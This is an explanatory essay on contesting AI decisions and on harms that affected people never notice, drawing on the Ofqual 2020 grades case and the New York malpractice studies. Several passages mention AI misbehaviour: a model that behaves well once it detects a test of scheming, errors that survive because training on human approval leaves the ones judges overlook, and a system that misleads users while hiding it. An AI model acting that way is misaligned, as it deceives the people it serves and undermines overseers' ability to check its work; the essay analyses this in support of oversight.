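# Harms People Cannot Perceive and the Limits of Contesting Advanced AI

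## How is contestation supposed to correct an AI system's objective?

Contestation means challenging a decision so that somebody reviews or changes it, as people do with parking fines, exam marks and court judgments. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have been working out how people might contest the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. European data-protection law already grants a right to contest some fully automated decisions, and Australia's government made contestability one of its eight AI ethics principles. Much of this work concerns single mistakes, such as a loan that a bank should have granted. A larger hope is that if enough people object to what a system does, those who run it may learn that they gave it the wrong goal, and change the goal.

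An AI system's objective is what people train or instruct it to bring about. A bank may train a model to pick out applicants who will repay. The company behind a chatbot may train it to produce answers that human raters prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company wants answers that help people, but it cannot measure help directly, so it uses the ratings as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions some notorious proxies that went wrong, including health costs as a stand-in for health needs and a school's past results as a stand-in for what a current pupil would achieve.

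An AI system's objective is misspecified when it differs from what the people the system should serve want or need. Unlike a malfunctioning system, which fails at its task, a system with a misspecified objective may do its task very well, so engineers who test it against that task will find nothing to repair. Evidence of the mistake has to come from elsewhere, and the people the system affects are an obvious source.

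In AI, contestation is an affected person's challenge to a system's decision or conduct, meant to get someone to review or change it. Contestability is the property of a system or institution that makes such challenges possible and effective. Marco Almada's broad definition, quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), covers any system whose builders let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention in an automated decision. Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as information that a layperson can use to demand that an institution revoke a decision about them.

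### The correction loop

For a harm to end in a better objective, six things have to happen in order.

1. Harm. The system does something that leaves a person worse off.
2. Notice. The person recognises that they are worse off. For this they need a standard of comparison, such as what they had good reason to expect or what similar people received.
3. Attribution. The person traces the harm to the system. They have to know that a system played a part at all, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, recount findings that American states using algorithms sometimes failed to tell people that a decision had been made.
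4. Complaint. The person objects to someone who can act. This takes a channel, time, often money, and some knowledge of one's rights. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues describe, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation, and many of them ran into trouble: no instructions, or no reply.
5. Review. Somebody with the authority to reverse the decision examines it. The reviewer needs evidence, and a reason to look at it honestly. Huang and Grote point out that institutions may prefer to mask their errors, since an admitted error can cost them trust or expose them to liability.
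6. Changed objective. Those who run the system see that many complaints share a cause in what the system aims at, and they change the aim. They need a way of reading complaints together, and the power and the will to act on what they find.

Lyons and colleagues' model of the process covers the middle of this chain. It starts with a decision, followed by notice of the decision and of the right to challenge it, an explanation and a way to lodge the challenge, and finally a review. The institution gives notice by sending the person a message. This works for a refused loan but much less well for an AI system that drafts advice or computer code all day, because there is no single decision to announce and users must notice for themselves that something is wrong.

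Losses along the chain also compound. If 80% of cases survived each of the four steps from notice to review, reviewers would see about 41% of the harms. They would know something about the cases that failed late, since a rejected complaint leaves a file, but they would have no record of harms that went unnoticed.

### What the wearer knows

The classic argument for relying on laypeople's complaints, even though designers understand the system much better, comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defended democracy against the idea that experts should govern. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it.

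The remark gives the wearer and the shoemaker different roles, which people miss when they quote only the first half. The wearer contributes a fact that the shoemaker cannot get by inspecting the shoe, but need not know anything about leather and has no special authority over the repair. Dewey thought citizens and experts had similar roles in politics. Citizens needed to be able to judge what the findings of technical inquiries meant for their common concerns, but did not need the skill to carry out those inquiries. He also thought that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve.

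Applied to AI, this argument is about information, and it holds even for designers with the best intentions. Whether people deserve a say regardless of what they know is a separate question about legitimacy. Designers see averages and whatever their systems record, but an applicant knows things these can miss, such as that her job changed last month. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a lender whose file on an applicant contains public records about someone else with the same name. The applicant could easily correct the mistake, but only if she saw the file.

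But a pinching shoe is an unusually easy harm to identify, because it hurts at once, in a definite place, and the wearer knows about the shoe. Dewey did not think public life was generally like that. In the same book, he observed that people suffer many consequences of modern industry without knowing them, because they cannot trace them to their origins. His example was the American farmers who took on mortgages during the boom around the First World War and then watched their market shrink. They felt the harm but could hardly have identified its cause.

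### What it takes to overturn a decision

Once a complaint reaches a reviewer, it needs grounds, and Freiesleben and colleagues give the most exact account of what those are. They imagine a decision maker who cares about a yes-or-no fact that it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay or whether a student cheated. This fact, *y*, is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the normatively correct decision matches it. The decision maker instead looks at measured features *x*, such as income and debts, and says yes when the probability of *y* = 1 given those features exceeds a threshold. The threshold reflects how much risk of error the decision maker accepts. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the true probability and the true features would yield. The actual decision uses an estimated probability and recorded features, and either can be wrong.

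A decision is normatively contestable if it fails to match *y*, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct decision, as when the bank refuses someone it should have lent to under its own rule, given her real features and the real odds. A decision can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable. If a bank refuses an applicant with a very bad record who would later win the lottery and repay, the refusal is normatively contestable, but the applicant has no way to show it.

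Contestability differs from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as paying off a loan before reapplying. Recourse assumes the decision was right, while people contest a decision because they suspect it was wrong. A person who follows recourse advice adapts to the system without changing it, so the system's objective goes uncorrected.

The standard tools of explainable AI provide weaker grounds for contestation than many researchers had expected. A counterfactual explanation tells a loan applicant what would have changed the result, for example $5,000 more in income. LIME, another tool, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around her case. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, which seems absurd and may well reveal an error. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the applicant's intuition is sound,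 a conflict between it and the explanation establishes only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Most models are wrong somewhere, so the bank can concede the point and still refuse her.

They accept three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own decision. The most surprising is predictive multiplicity, which means that developers could usually have trained many models that perform equally well and differ only in choices such as a random seed. If six of ten such models reject the applicant and four approve her, at least four are wrong whatever the right answer is, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of misjudging her. This assumes that the features are accurate and that there is no good reason to prefer the model the bank used. The second kind, incorrect feature values, is more familiar. If correcting the file flips the result, the bank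 can defend its original decision only by doubting its own model. The third is overruling evidence, meaning relevant facts that the model never considered, such as the drafts and version history of a student whom a school accuses of cheating.

This is a demanding standard. An applicant cannot train ten models, so the bank would have to supply the comparison. Huang and Grote require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, and a well-chosen counterfactual can sometimes provide it.

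### One decision and the objective behind many

All of these grounds concern whether a decision follows the decision maker's own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and set aside challenges to the principles themselves, such as a student's argument that schools should not punish the use of generative AI in exams at all. If an AI system's objective is wrong, every decision can still be correct under both definitions, and every appeal on these grounds should fail.

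Even after successful appeals lead a bank to correct a thousand files, it can go on lending by the same rule. Someone who appeals usually argues that the institution misapplied its rule to them, while the evidence that the rule is bad tends to be scattered across many people's cases. Huang and Grote treat defending a whole model as a different task from contestation, and they assign it to developers and institutions. That division is sensible in principle, but it means that an ordinary appeals process can work well and never reach the sixth step.

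### England's exam grades in 2020

Contestation sometimes does correct a system's objective. In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary directed Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, to ensure that pupils still received grades, and the objective he set was a pattern of grades similar to other years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results, allowing for how the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and exam boards used the rankings to decide whose grades to change. Ofqual had good reason not to simply accept the teachers' grades, which would have raised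 the share of A*, the top grade at A level (the exams on which English universities base admission), from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year.

The model was crude compared with modern AI, but its objective could be wrong in the same way. Pupils wanted a grade for their own ability, but the grade they got depended heavily on how earlier pupils at their school had performed.

Results came out on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the process had lowered 39.1% of A-level grades from what teachers had submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 67% of pupils had at least one grade lowered.

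The harm was easy to notice because everyone received a letter grade on the same day, and most had a fair idea of what grade to expect. Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of centre* (2020) warned schools that revealing teachers' grades before results day might count as malpractice, but it allowed schools to release them afterwards. A pupil could then compare the teacher's grade with the one awarded. The harm was also easy to attribute to the model, since Ofqual had announced the model in advance and published its details on results day.

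Schools could appeal over errors in applying the process, but pupils could not challenge their teachers' grades or rankings. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) gave as one reason that moving one pupil up the ranking would have "negative implications" for others. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator had worried about bright pupils at historically weak schools, who accounted for roughly 0.2% of grades, and had counted on appeals to correct their grades. An appeals system meant to correct so few grades could not have dealt with the anger over 39.1% of them.

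So the pressure came from outside it. Scotland had already abandoned its own standardised grades on 11 August. Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests* reports that on 15 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, was still insisting on "No U-turn, no change", and that Ofqual published guidance on using mock exams in appeals and withdrew it within hours. On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, announced that pupils would receive the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020).

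That changed the objective itself, which went much further than upholding a batch of appeals. Explaining the reason to MPs, Taylor said the approach had lost public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended it to", and he did not believe a better algorithm would have made the results much more acceptable. He also reported that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation, held before any grades were issued, had supported the aims of standardisation. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that the exam regulators had checked their results mostly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before release.

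Two things complicate this success. First, the new objective harmed the following year's candidates, who had no results to contest in August 2020. The share of A-level grades at A or above ended up 12.9 percentage points higher than in 2019, and Taylor warned that these candidates would be competing for the same opportunities as the pupils who held those grades. Second, Williamson may have known about the problem before pupils contested their results. Tes, an education magazine, reported that Sir Jon Coles, the head of a school trust, told the Covid inquiry he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" and been told it was too late to do anything. Williamson said he did not recall this. If Coles is right, an expert had warned the minister in advance, but the grading changed only after the affected pupils contested it.

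The pupils graded by Ofqual's formula were well placed to object, because they had a visible result, a known cause and a second opinion from a teacher who knew their work. If Ofqual had never collected teachers' grades, a disappointed pupil would have found it far harder to tell a bad formula from a fair but unwelcome mark. A person's evaluative ability is how reliably they can tell good AI work from bad, given the time, information and help available, and the second step of the loop depends on it. An unperceived harm is one that the sufferer does not recognise as a harm, so that person makes no complaint for a reviewer to consider. Contestation can correct an objective only if somebody notices the harm.

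## When does a harm go unnoticed by the people it affects?

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) criticized the sociology of law for studying courts and officials while neglecting the injuries that never reach them. They divided the making of a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury by recognizing an experience as harmful, blames by holding somebody responsible and believing that something might be done, and claims by asking that somebody for a remedy. These steps correspond to notice, attribution and complaint in the correction loop.

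Felstiner and colleagues asked readers to imagine a population living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some people have developed cancer from the radiation, and some of them do not know they are sick. Felstiner and colleagues called this an unperceived injurious experience. Until these people learn of their illness, they have nothing to dispute. Felstiner and colleagues thought researchers should find out how those who learn they are sick differ from those who do not in class, schooling, work and social ties, and whether the people responsible for the radiation had manipulated the information.

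*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* also gives the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. They knew they were short of breath, but they assumed anyone would be after ten years of that work. Asbestosis became an acknowledged, compensable disease only when they stopped taking this for granted. So people can miss a harm because they do not know a fact about themselves, or because they know it and think it normal. Expectations matter even for small losses. A note in the paper suggests that better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with their purchases because they expect more, not because they buy worse goods.

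Felstiner and colleagues believed that most injuries drop out early in the process that leads to a dispute. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they blame nobody, or they complain to friends but never to the person responsible. They wrote that naming, which means recognizing an experience as an injury, "may be the critical transformation", though they admitted that it is hard to study.

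Governments that want fairer access to justice waive court fees, open small-claims courts and pay for lawyers. These reforms help people who already have a grievance, but Felstiner and colleagues suspected that social advantage also determines who comes to have one. If they are right, many such reforms start too late and may widen the gap they were meant to close. An appeals desk for AI decisions has the same weakness, because people use it only once they have a grievance.

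### Six reasons for missing a harm

The simplest reason a harm goes unnoticed is that someone else has the facts. Suppose an AI shopping assistant recommends whichever kettle earns the assistant's owner the highest commission. The buyer gets a decent kettle and never sees the cheaper one. She would need no special skill to understand the problem immediately if someone showed her the commission.

Other harms go unnoticed because people lack the skill to recognize them, even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI system to build him a website, and the code has a flaw that lets strangers read his customers' addresses. He can look at every line of the code, but he only knows how to check whether the site works, and it does. More disclosure will not help him, because he lacks the skill to evaluate what he can already see.

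A third reason people miss a harm is that it can appear long after its cause. An AI tutor that does too much of a pupil's homework can leave her with good marks this year but weak algebra the next. By the time she struggles, she can blame a new teacher or a harder course, and the tutor has already treated many other pupils the same way.

Sometimes people know they are worse off but cannot trace the cause. Suppose most landlords in a city set rents with the same software, which has learned to keep them from undercutting one another because they all earn more that way. A tenant sees his rent go up and blames the housing market. Felstiner and colleagues would class this with complaints about the weather or inflation, which accuse no one in particular. Strictly speaking, this is a failure of attribution, since the tenant has noticed his loss. But he does not recognise it as a harm that anyone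 did to him, so a reviewer will hear as little from him as from the woman with the kettle. Dewey's indebted farmers were in much the same position.

Some harms are visible only in aggregate. Suppose a fair lender would approve 50% of the applicants from some group, and a slightly biased model approves 45%. Of every 100 applicants, the model refuses 55, and if the bias only turns approvals into refusals, five of those refusals are due to it. A refused applicant therefore has a one in eleven chance of having been refused because of the bias, and she cannot tell from her own letter whether she was. A statistician comparing this group with one that the model treats fairly would need about 1,600 applicants from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

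Finally, a person may lack the concept needed to understand the harm. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term hermeneutical injustice for cases in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job because a professor was harassing her. As *Hermeneutical Injustice* recounts, when Wood applied for unemployment insurance and had to explain why she had quit, she could find nothing better to write than "personal reasons". She did not get the insurance. The term "sexual harassment" came later, when women planning a public meeting about such behaviour needed a name for it.

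Wood knew something was wrong, since she had quit her job over it. The missing concept hurt her mainly when she had to explain herself to an official. Wendy Sanford, another woman in Fricker's account, came closer to not noticing. She took her depression after childbirth for a personal failing, when it was a medical condition that other women had too. Something similar could happen to a man who lets an AI assistant draft every awkward message to his family and finds, a year later, that he has less to say to them. He puts it down to tiredness. If the assistant is the cause, he has no settled word for what it has done to him and is unlikely to complain.

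Several of these reasons often apply at once. People downwind of a test site may not know how much radiation reached them. Cancer may appear only after many years, and detecting it early takes a doctor. Even then, the doctor can seldom say whether fallout caused a particular tumour, so the clearest evidence may be the number of cases in the district. Publishing the radiation records would remove only the first of these obstacles.

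### Who could notice instead

A harm its victim misses may still be obvious to someone else. Harms can be graded by the minimum skill and help needed to detect them.

| Who could detect the harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The affected person | A lender's model uses the wrong income, and the applicant can see her file |
| An expert | A security engineer would find the flaw in the shopkeeper's website during an ordinary review |
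| An unaided human, but only with exceptional skill or time | The best specialists would need months to find the bad step in a very long engineering calculation |
| A human with AI help | A weakness depends on how thousands of programs interact; engineers can confirm it once an AI system points it out, but would never have found it |
| Nobody | An AI adviser steers a government towards the worse of two policies, and no one can ever learn how the other would have gone |

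The table groups harms by who could detect them, though people often fail to detect harms they could. A harm that an applicant could discover by opening her file belongs in the top row even if she never opens it. Harms also move between rows as information and expectations change. Shipyard workers could recognize their shortness of breath as evidence of injury once they no longer thought it normal, and an error in an applicant's recorded income becomes harder to detect if the lender stops letting applicants see their files.

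People can complain about harms they notice, and professional inspection can add those that an expert can see. The argument about advanced AI concerns harms that a competent expert would miss. AI may be able to point out some of these, but this helps people only if they can check what it points out, or at least have good reason to trust it. If they can do neither, they are in practice no better off than if nobody could detect the harm.

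### Does a harm have to be felt?

People can feel the effects of a harm without recognising it. The cancer patient will suffer whether or not she learns what caused her illness, and the tenant has less to spend each month. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can count both as harms. It may seem odd to call something a harm if nobody will ever notice it, partly because people confuse harms they do not recognise with harms they do not feel. The real disagreement is about harms that never make a person's life feel any worse, such as a deception that lasts until death.

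Philosophers use the term "experience requirement" for the principle that nothing can be bad for a person unless it affects their experience. Epicurus held a version of it, arguing that all good and evil lie in sensation and that death, which ends sensation, is therefore nothing to us. Thomas Nagel (1970) rejected the requirement in *Death* as part of his argument that death can be a misfortune. He considered the everyday version, that what you don't know can't hurt you. If that were true, a man whose friends betray him, mock him behind his back and treat him politely to his face would have suffered no misfortune, so long as he never found out.

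Nagel expects readers to find this hard to accept, but he also gives an argument. Defenders of the requirement say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it, but this does not explain why they suffer. If betrayal is bad for a person before he discovers it, his distress makes sense, because he has learned that something bad happened to him.

Nagel's other main example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining desires, and he does not mind his state. Nagel thinks this is plainly a severe misfortune for the man himself, but recognizing it requires comparing him with the person he was and could have been. On this view, good and bad fortune happen to a person with a history and possibilities, so his feelings at one moment do not show everything that has happened to him.

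A defender of the experience requirement can reply that the betrayed man's friends wronged him without harming him. They broke faith with him and risked his making a painful discovery, but if he dies happy, the betrayal never affected his experience. This reply works fairly well for betrayal but much less well for the brain injury, which may be nobody's fault. A better reply in that case, which Nagel himself raises, is that the intelligent adult is gone, so no one is left to pity.

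Another problem is deciding which lost possibilities count as harms, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we are not always harmed by what deprives us of things. Nagel accepted that there must be a limit, and remarked that blindness is no misfortune for a mole. A patient whose AI doctor overlooks a standard treatment has lost something she could reasonably have had, while one whose AI doctor fails to invent a new cure has not. If AI systems come to invent cures routinely, the second patient's complaint will start to resemble the first's, although neither patient feels any different.

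Nagel seems right that deception can harm people who never discover it, but correcting an AI system's objective does not require settling that question. Most people want their friends to be loyal, which is more than wanting never to discover a betrayal. They presumably want the same of an AI adviser. If a system aims only to keep its users from discovering that it misleads them, its objective differs from what they want and is therefore misspecified, even if "harm" refers only to things people feel.

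### By whose standard

Felstiner and colleagues saw that unperceived injury has no clear boundary until somebody decides what counts as an injury. They defined an injury as any experience that the person who has it disvalues. This definition is awkward for unperceived injuries, since nobody can disvalue something they are unaware of. A natural fix is to count whatever the person would object to if they had the relevant facts, skills and concepts. The downwind patient would certainly object to her cancer. The woman with the kettle might or might not mind about the commission, so whether it counts as an injury depends on her.

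Under the repair, people's own values still determine what counts as a harm, and experts supply only what is missing, much as Dewey's shoemaker supplies a knowledge of leather. But nobody can observe what a person would say under such conditions, so in practice an expert has to guess. The repair also gives the wrong answer when a system has shaped people's wants so that they would not object even with all the facts.

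Researchers who want to count unperceived harms must define harm. If they impose their own definition, they may miss injuries that matter to people, but if each subject applies a different one, the totals combine harms that are not comparable. Asking people about a harm can also change their answers. For example, to learn why some shipyard workers do not realise they have asbestosis, a researcher must first distinguish them from healthy workers, but questions about symptoms may alert the sick workers to their illness and worry the healthy ones.

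Felstiner and colleagues suggested two ways to study harms that people have not noticed. One is to infer from population totals. For example, if 30% of an exposed population will develop cancer and only 10% know that they are sick, a researcher can compare the schooling of that 10% with everyone else's. If schooling does not affect who develops cancer, more schooling among the 10% suggests that education helps people notice. The other way is to look at records instead of asking people, for example by reading loan contracts to find house buyers who accepted unfair terms.

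### Medical negligence in New York

The best-known measurement of the gap between injury and complaint comes from a Harvard team's study of hospital patients. Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and several co-authors (1991) drew a random sample of 31,429 patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984. They compared what doctors found in the medical records with the state's data on malpractice claims. Earlier work had compared only totals. The economist Patricia Danzon had estimated that California had ten negligent injuries for every claim in the 1970s, but her figures could not show whether the people who claimed were the ones injured by negligence.

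The full paper, reprinted in the Congressional Record and available from the US government archive GovInfo, sets out the method. The sample came from 51 hospitals, which at first located 30,195 of the records. Nurses and records administrators screened these for 18 warning signs and passed 7,817 to physicians. Two physicians judged each case independently, and a third settled disagreements. They looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that were caused at least partly by treatment and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled on discharge. They classed an adverse event as negligent if the care fell below the standard expected of an average practitioner. The team then used names, addresses and other details to match patients to a state database of claims reported up to May 1989.

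| What reviewers found in the record | Patients | Claims | Estimated share who claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 22,378 | 12 | 0.045% |
| A warning sign, but no injury from treatment | 6,275 | 14 | 0.18% |
| An injury from treatment possible but unlikely | 335 | 3 | 0.30% |
| An injury from treatment, without negligence | 853 | 10 | 0.79% |
| An injury from negligent treatment | 280 | 8 | 1.53% |

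The last column weights each patient by the number of patients in the state they represent. Without this weighting, the rate would be 8 in 280, or 2.9%. The 1.53% estimate rests on only eight claims, and its 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 3.2%. Even at 3.2%, nearly 97% of negligently injured patients would have made no claim. Of the 47 claims the team matched to these hospital stays, 39 came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

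Claims were much more informative than their absence. Reviewers found negligence in 17% of the cases with a claim, about 18 times the rate of 0.93% in the whole sample. Among patients who did not claim, the rate was 0.90%, barely below the overall rate. A hospital would have had good reason to investigate every claim, but it would have learned almost nothing by taking the absence of a claim as a sign of good care. Localio and colleagues also warned against judging quality by the number of claims, because claim rates can vary widely while the rate of negligence stays the same.

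Patients also stayed silent for reasons other than ignorance. Localio and colleagues did not interview patients, and they list failure to recognise negligent care last among the possible reasons. Some patients had insurance that covered their costs, or did not want to fall out with their doctor. Others may have thought the injury minor or the chance of success too small, or found lawyers repugnant. Lawyers also turned down most cases unlikely to win a large award.

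Reluctance alone can keep many people from complaining about a harm they have noticed. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, a population study from Tromsø in Norway, covers 1,116 people who believed, rightly or wrongly, that medical care had harmed them. About 41% had considered complaining and 28% had complained in person, but only 11% had complained in writing. Since a letter is much cheaper than an American lawsuit, the New York figures could have shown few lawsuits even if every injured patient had known about the negligence.

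Evidence from other American states points the same way. *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992 and found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. Compared with patients who sued for negligence, those who did not had seven times the odds of being 75 or older, and were also more likely to have only a minor disability or to be on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers suspected that poorer patients had trouble finding lawyers. *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim*, a study of families and their children, reports that income and the mother's education made no difference to whether a family claimed, while families with health insurance claimed less. This is at least weak evidence against the idea that schooling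 decides who notices a harm, although the study measured who claimed rather than who noticed.

### What the critics dispute

The Harvard findings became evidence in a long American argument about whether patients sue too much. Anderson, who chaired a malpractice insurer and so had an interest in the answer, attacked them in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice*, but several of his points are fair. More than half of the adverse events were minor and healed within a month, and some happened to people who were already dying. Families often have good reasons not to sue in such cases. The doctors who reviewed the records also disagreed a great deal. In 58% of adverse events at least one reviewer identified an error in the patient's care, yet the study counted only about half that share as negligent. When a second team reviewed 318 of the records, it found roughly as many injuries, but not in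 the same patients.

Those disagreements make any single verdict hard to trust, but they affect the overall rate much less. When Localio and colleagues counted every case in which even one physician had seen negligence, the share of victims who claimed changed only from 1.53% to 1.51%. To address the point about minor injuries, they also left out everyone who recovered within six months and kept only cases with strong or certain evidence of negligence. They still estimated that about 5,400 patients a year across the state did not claim, compared with about 3,570 who made claims of any kind.

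The study's other finding, that most claims involved no negligence, is much less certain. In *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, Baker (2005) accepts that few victims file claims, but calls the evidence that most claims lacked negligence "small and precarious". Other studies using different methods have confirmed that few victims claim. The Harvard researchers reported that their two review teams agreed on negligence in 93% of records. In most of those records neither team had found an injury, so they never had to judge negligence. Baker puts agreement on the remaining cases at 73%. The Harvard researchers also calculated that treating the doubtful cases as negligent would raise the share of claims involving negligence from 17% to about 50%.

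Some of the apparently baseless claims may have contained information that the reviewers lacked. Five of the 12 claimants whose records showed no warning sign said that a doctor had failed to diagnose them at an outpatient visit before they entered hospital. A hospital file could record excellent treatment of a cancer but nothing about the earlier appointment where a doctor should have caught it. Like Dewey's wearer, the patients knew about that appointment firsthand, but a count based on experts' reading of the files would have classed them as mistaken.

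A later study that started from claims was more favourable to claimants. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. The doctors found injuries due to error in 63% of them, though they could see how each case had ended, which may have coloured their judgment, and "error" is a broader category than negligence. To explain the remaining claims, Studdert and colleagues pointed to how hard it is for patients and their lawyers to discover what happened before they make a claim. They did not think that opportunistic lawyers explained most of these claims. A patient may therefore have to make a claim to find out whether there was an error.

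When doctors judged whether an error had caused the injury, their agreement was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses, on a scale called kappa where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. So experts often disagree even about harms they can in principle detect, particularly when the mistake was a failure to see something.

The Harvard team could measure the harms patients had missed only because physicians could find at least some of them in the files. The same method would fail, without anyone realising, for AI work that ordinary experts cannot judge. Reviewers would pass flawed work as sound, so their study would undercount unnoticed harms.

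## Do people miss a larger share of AI errors as systems improve?

The claim that errors in AI work are becoming harder to notice can mean that people miss a growing share of the errors, that they miss a growing number of them, or that the errors they miss do more damage than before. Any one of these can be true without the others. Technical work is a good place to test all three because a program or a statistical claim is often clearly right or wrong, whatever its user thinks.

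### An invented example

Suppose a company releases three versions of an AI system, one after another, and people use each for a million tasks.

| Version | Errors | Share that people miss | Errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |

People miss a larger share of errors with each version, but the number they miss rises by a fifth from Version 1 to Version 2 and then falls by more than half in Version 3. People miss nine in ten of Version 3's errors, yet someone who relies on it is less than half as likely to suffer an unnoticed error as someone who relied on Version 1.

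The share of errors that people miss rises whenever the number they catch falls by a larger percentage than the number they miss. From Version 1 to Version 3, the number caught fell by more than 99% and the number missed fell by 55%. This can happen even if people's judgment hasn't worsened, because the company may have fixed the most obvious errors first.

The share still matters for contestation because it determines how many of its errors the company hears about. If every error that people catch leads to a complaint, complaints fall from 900 to 80 to 5. Between Versions 1 and 2 they fall by 91% while the number of unnoticed errors grows, so a company that judged quality by complaints would see Version 2 as an improvement even though it left more users with hidden faults. The New York hospitals had the same problem, since the absence of a malpractice claim was almost no evidence of good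 care. The five complaints about Version 3 may also concern quite different faults from the 45 that nobody reports.

Damage depends on how much each missed error costs and how much people use the system. Suppose a missed error cost $1,000 when people gave Version 1 small jobs, and costs $10,000 now that they trust Version 3 with large ones. The damage per million tasks rises from $100,000 to $450,000, even though people miss fewer errors. If people also use Version 3 for ten times as many tasks, the total is $4.5 million.

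### What could push the share up

The simplest reason to expect people to miss a larger share of errors is that developers remove the ones they can see. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this reasoning to AI systems that do AI safety research. They argue that if developers train a system on the approval of human judges, the errors that remain will be the ones those judges tend to overlook.

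Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human researcher would make. Suppose an AI agent writes a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test". The model under test might read the file name and behave well. A reviewer would understand the problem at once if someone pointed it out, but might never think to check the file name. Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without measurements, and they grant that many errors in today's AI research are fairly easy to catch.

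AI work can also become too difficult for its reviewers to check reliably. In a pilot for *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), doctoral-level specialists checked long research reports that AI systems had written by searching the scientific literature. The specialists were slower and less reliable when a report was even slightly outside their specialty. Someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on how such models look up documents, although an outsider would consider both topics part of the same field. A difficult claim could take hours to check, and one report could contain hundreds of claims.

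A growing volume of AI output can also raise the share of errors people miss, even if they catch every error in the work they check. Suppose an editor has time to check ten reports a week and finds every error in them. She misses nothing if an AI system writes ten reports a week, but if it writes a hundred, she misses about 90% of the errors, even though they are no harder to see.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of ordinary coding agents that worked on optimisation theory and several areas of physical science, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, with drafts and proposals running to about 1,700 pages. The two researchers estimated that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which is encouraging but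 doesn't show whether the rest contains any.

Reviewers may also get worse with time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. The paper describes users who approve so many requests from an AI agent that they stop reading them, and experienced programmers who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, few of which followed the same reviewers for long.

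Removing visible errors raises the share of errors that people miss, but it harms nobody because the number they miss stays the same. The share also rises when reviewers are tired, overloaded or out of practice and miss errors they would once have caught. In that case the number of missed errors rises too, unless the system improves fast enough to make up for it.

### What experts catch

Most people know that AI systems make mistakes. In the public survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and majorities believed that it gets facts wrong and makes things up. Finding the mistake in a particular answer is much harder.

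Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists can check AI-written reports. They recruited doctoral students who had each published research in their field, such as public health or control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, AI systems produced reports on them, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. Among the claims to check, the researchers hid 143 that they already knew to be correct or wrong. They had altered 120 of these to introduce an error modelled on real AI failures, such as a misattributed source or a cause swapped with its effect, and the other 23 were correct. The students knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

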